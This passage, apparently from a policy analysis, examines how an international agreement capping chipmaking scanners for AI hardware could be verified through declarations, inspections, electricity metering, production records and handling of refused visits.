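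For a cap, the useful warning time runs from the first convincing sign to the first significant output. Assume a hall takes two years to build, the first machine takes another year and a half, and installation and trials in a fab take at least a year. Construction would then have to begin four and a half years before mass production, which is 2028 to 2030 on the official goal, 2030 to 2032 on Patel's view, and 2032 to 2034 on the lower range from Low and colleagues. Observers who noticed the hall only when it was complete would have two and a half years left. If they noticed only a rise in the fab's electricity use, they would have almost no warning.

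There may be much less warning for immersion DUV, because production has reportedly begun. UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years. Patel guesses that China could make around 100 DUV machines of all types a year by 2030, but calls this a shot in the dark. Low and colleagues expect large-scale use of Chinese immersion machines for 7 nm chips only in the mid-2030s. Power use is little help in finding these machines, so a cap that covered them would have to rely more on inspections and human sources.

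### What an agreement could add

Baker and colleagues divide verifying an AI agreement into two tasks, confirming that declared activity follows the rules and confirming that nothing undeclared exists. The same division would work for scanners. Governments could declare every scanner, every fab that uses one, every assembly hall and every EUV test stand above a certain power. A scanner at any other address would then violate the agreement, whatever its stated purpose.

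Declarations would also shorten the search. If owners could show that 900 of the 1,000 buildings in the example had another use, any of the remaining 100 that showed a single sign would have a 15% chance of being a real site, up from 1.8%.

If inspectors had the right to visit flagged buildings, analysts could act on weaker evidence. Without visits, analysts need enough evidence to accuse someone, so they might wait for three independent signs and miss the real site 27% of the time. If visits were allowed, they could send inspectors to all 51 or so buildings that show a single sign. One team, spending two working days at each, would finish in about five months and have a 90% chance of finding the site. Whether several signs shared a cause would hardly matter, because the inspectors would look inside.

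The notice period would have to be short, but it could be days rather than hours. Nobody could dismantle a machine that fills a factory floor and remove it within a few days without heavy lorries coming to the site. A light source small enough to remove overnight, like the one Langdao Silex took to a trade fair, would not make chips.

In declared fabs and any buildings joined to them by wafer bridges, inspectors could count the scanners, record their serial numbers and put cameras on the doors large enough for a scanner module. Scher and Thiergart propose similar visits to data centres, where inspectors would count AI chips and install cameras. They say these checks could begin immediately if governments granted access.

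Separate meters on the scanner circuits could cover the time between visits. They would show the start of another EUV scanner on a monitored line within about a day, while whole-fab readings would take a month or more to show it. But an owner could power an undeclared scanner through an unmetered cable. To rule that out, inspectors would have to meter every supply line in the fab and check that the readings add up to the total at the main connection. Good billing meters have errors of 0.2 to 0.5%, or 0.2 to 0.5 MW in a 104 MW fab. This check should therefore reveal an unmetered EUV scanner drawing 1.17 MW, but it would miss an immersion machine drawing 0.16 MW.

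Production records would give another check. In a fab with ten declared EUV scanners, an eleventh adds about 1% to the electricity use but 10% to the number of EUV passes the fab can make. If the fab shipped more wafers than its declared scanners could expose, the owner would have to explain how. For this check, inspectors would need to know how many EUV layers each wafer has, a number chipmakers guard closely.

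### Secrecy, intrusion and refusal

Chipmakers could object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. A visitor might see how the production line is arranged, and a fast meter on a scanner would reveal how many wafers it processes. The risk of leaks is real, since Low and colleagues report that Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times. A database of every scanner's location and running hours would be an obvious target.

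Much of this information does not have to leave the fab. A sealed meter that both sides had examined could report only how many scanners were running, without revealing the second-by-second readings. Baker and colleagues propose mutually vetted devices on the same principle for AI chips, but caution that suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still need development. Chipmakers already admit ASML's technicians, who install and service the machines under confidentiality agreements.

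Assembly halls are a harder case because the machine's design is the secret. The owner could cover the optics and let inspectors count the machines from outside. That would be enough at a declared hall, but the owner of an undeclared one would have to show enough of the equipment to prove it was something else, such as a satellite test chamber.

Visits would also disturb many innocent companies, which occupy 50 of the 51 inspected buildings in the example. A yearly limit on visits would stop governments from using them to harass or spy on foreign industry, but inspectors would have to choose sites more carefully, which again depends on how well they understand the signs. Baker and colleagues suggest confining AI verification to very large computing projects. A scanner agreement could likewise ignore university laboratories and small test stands.

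An owner or government might refuse a visit. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal a breach of its procedures, and that governments could presume that refusal indicates a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent owners refuse. Suppose 95% of guilty owners would refuse. If only 10% of innocent owners did, a refusal at a building with one sign would raise the chance of a real site from 1.8% to 15%. If half of them did, perhaps because many worked for the military, the chance would rise to only 3.3%. Treating refusal as a breach in itself would avoid having to guess how often innocent owners refuse.

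That works only for a government that has accepted the rules. Scher and Thiergart say verifying AI agreements will require substantial political will and some participation from the countries being monitored. China has reportedly classified the Shenzhen project as a national security effort, so it would probably demand exemptions for some sites before signing an agreement. Other governments could accept an exempt laboratory more safely than an exempt fab, provided no fab stood beside it.
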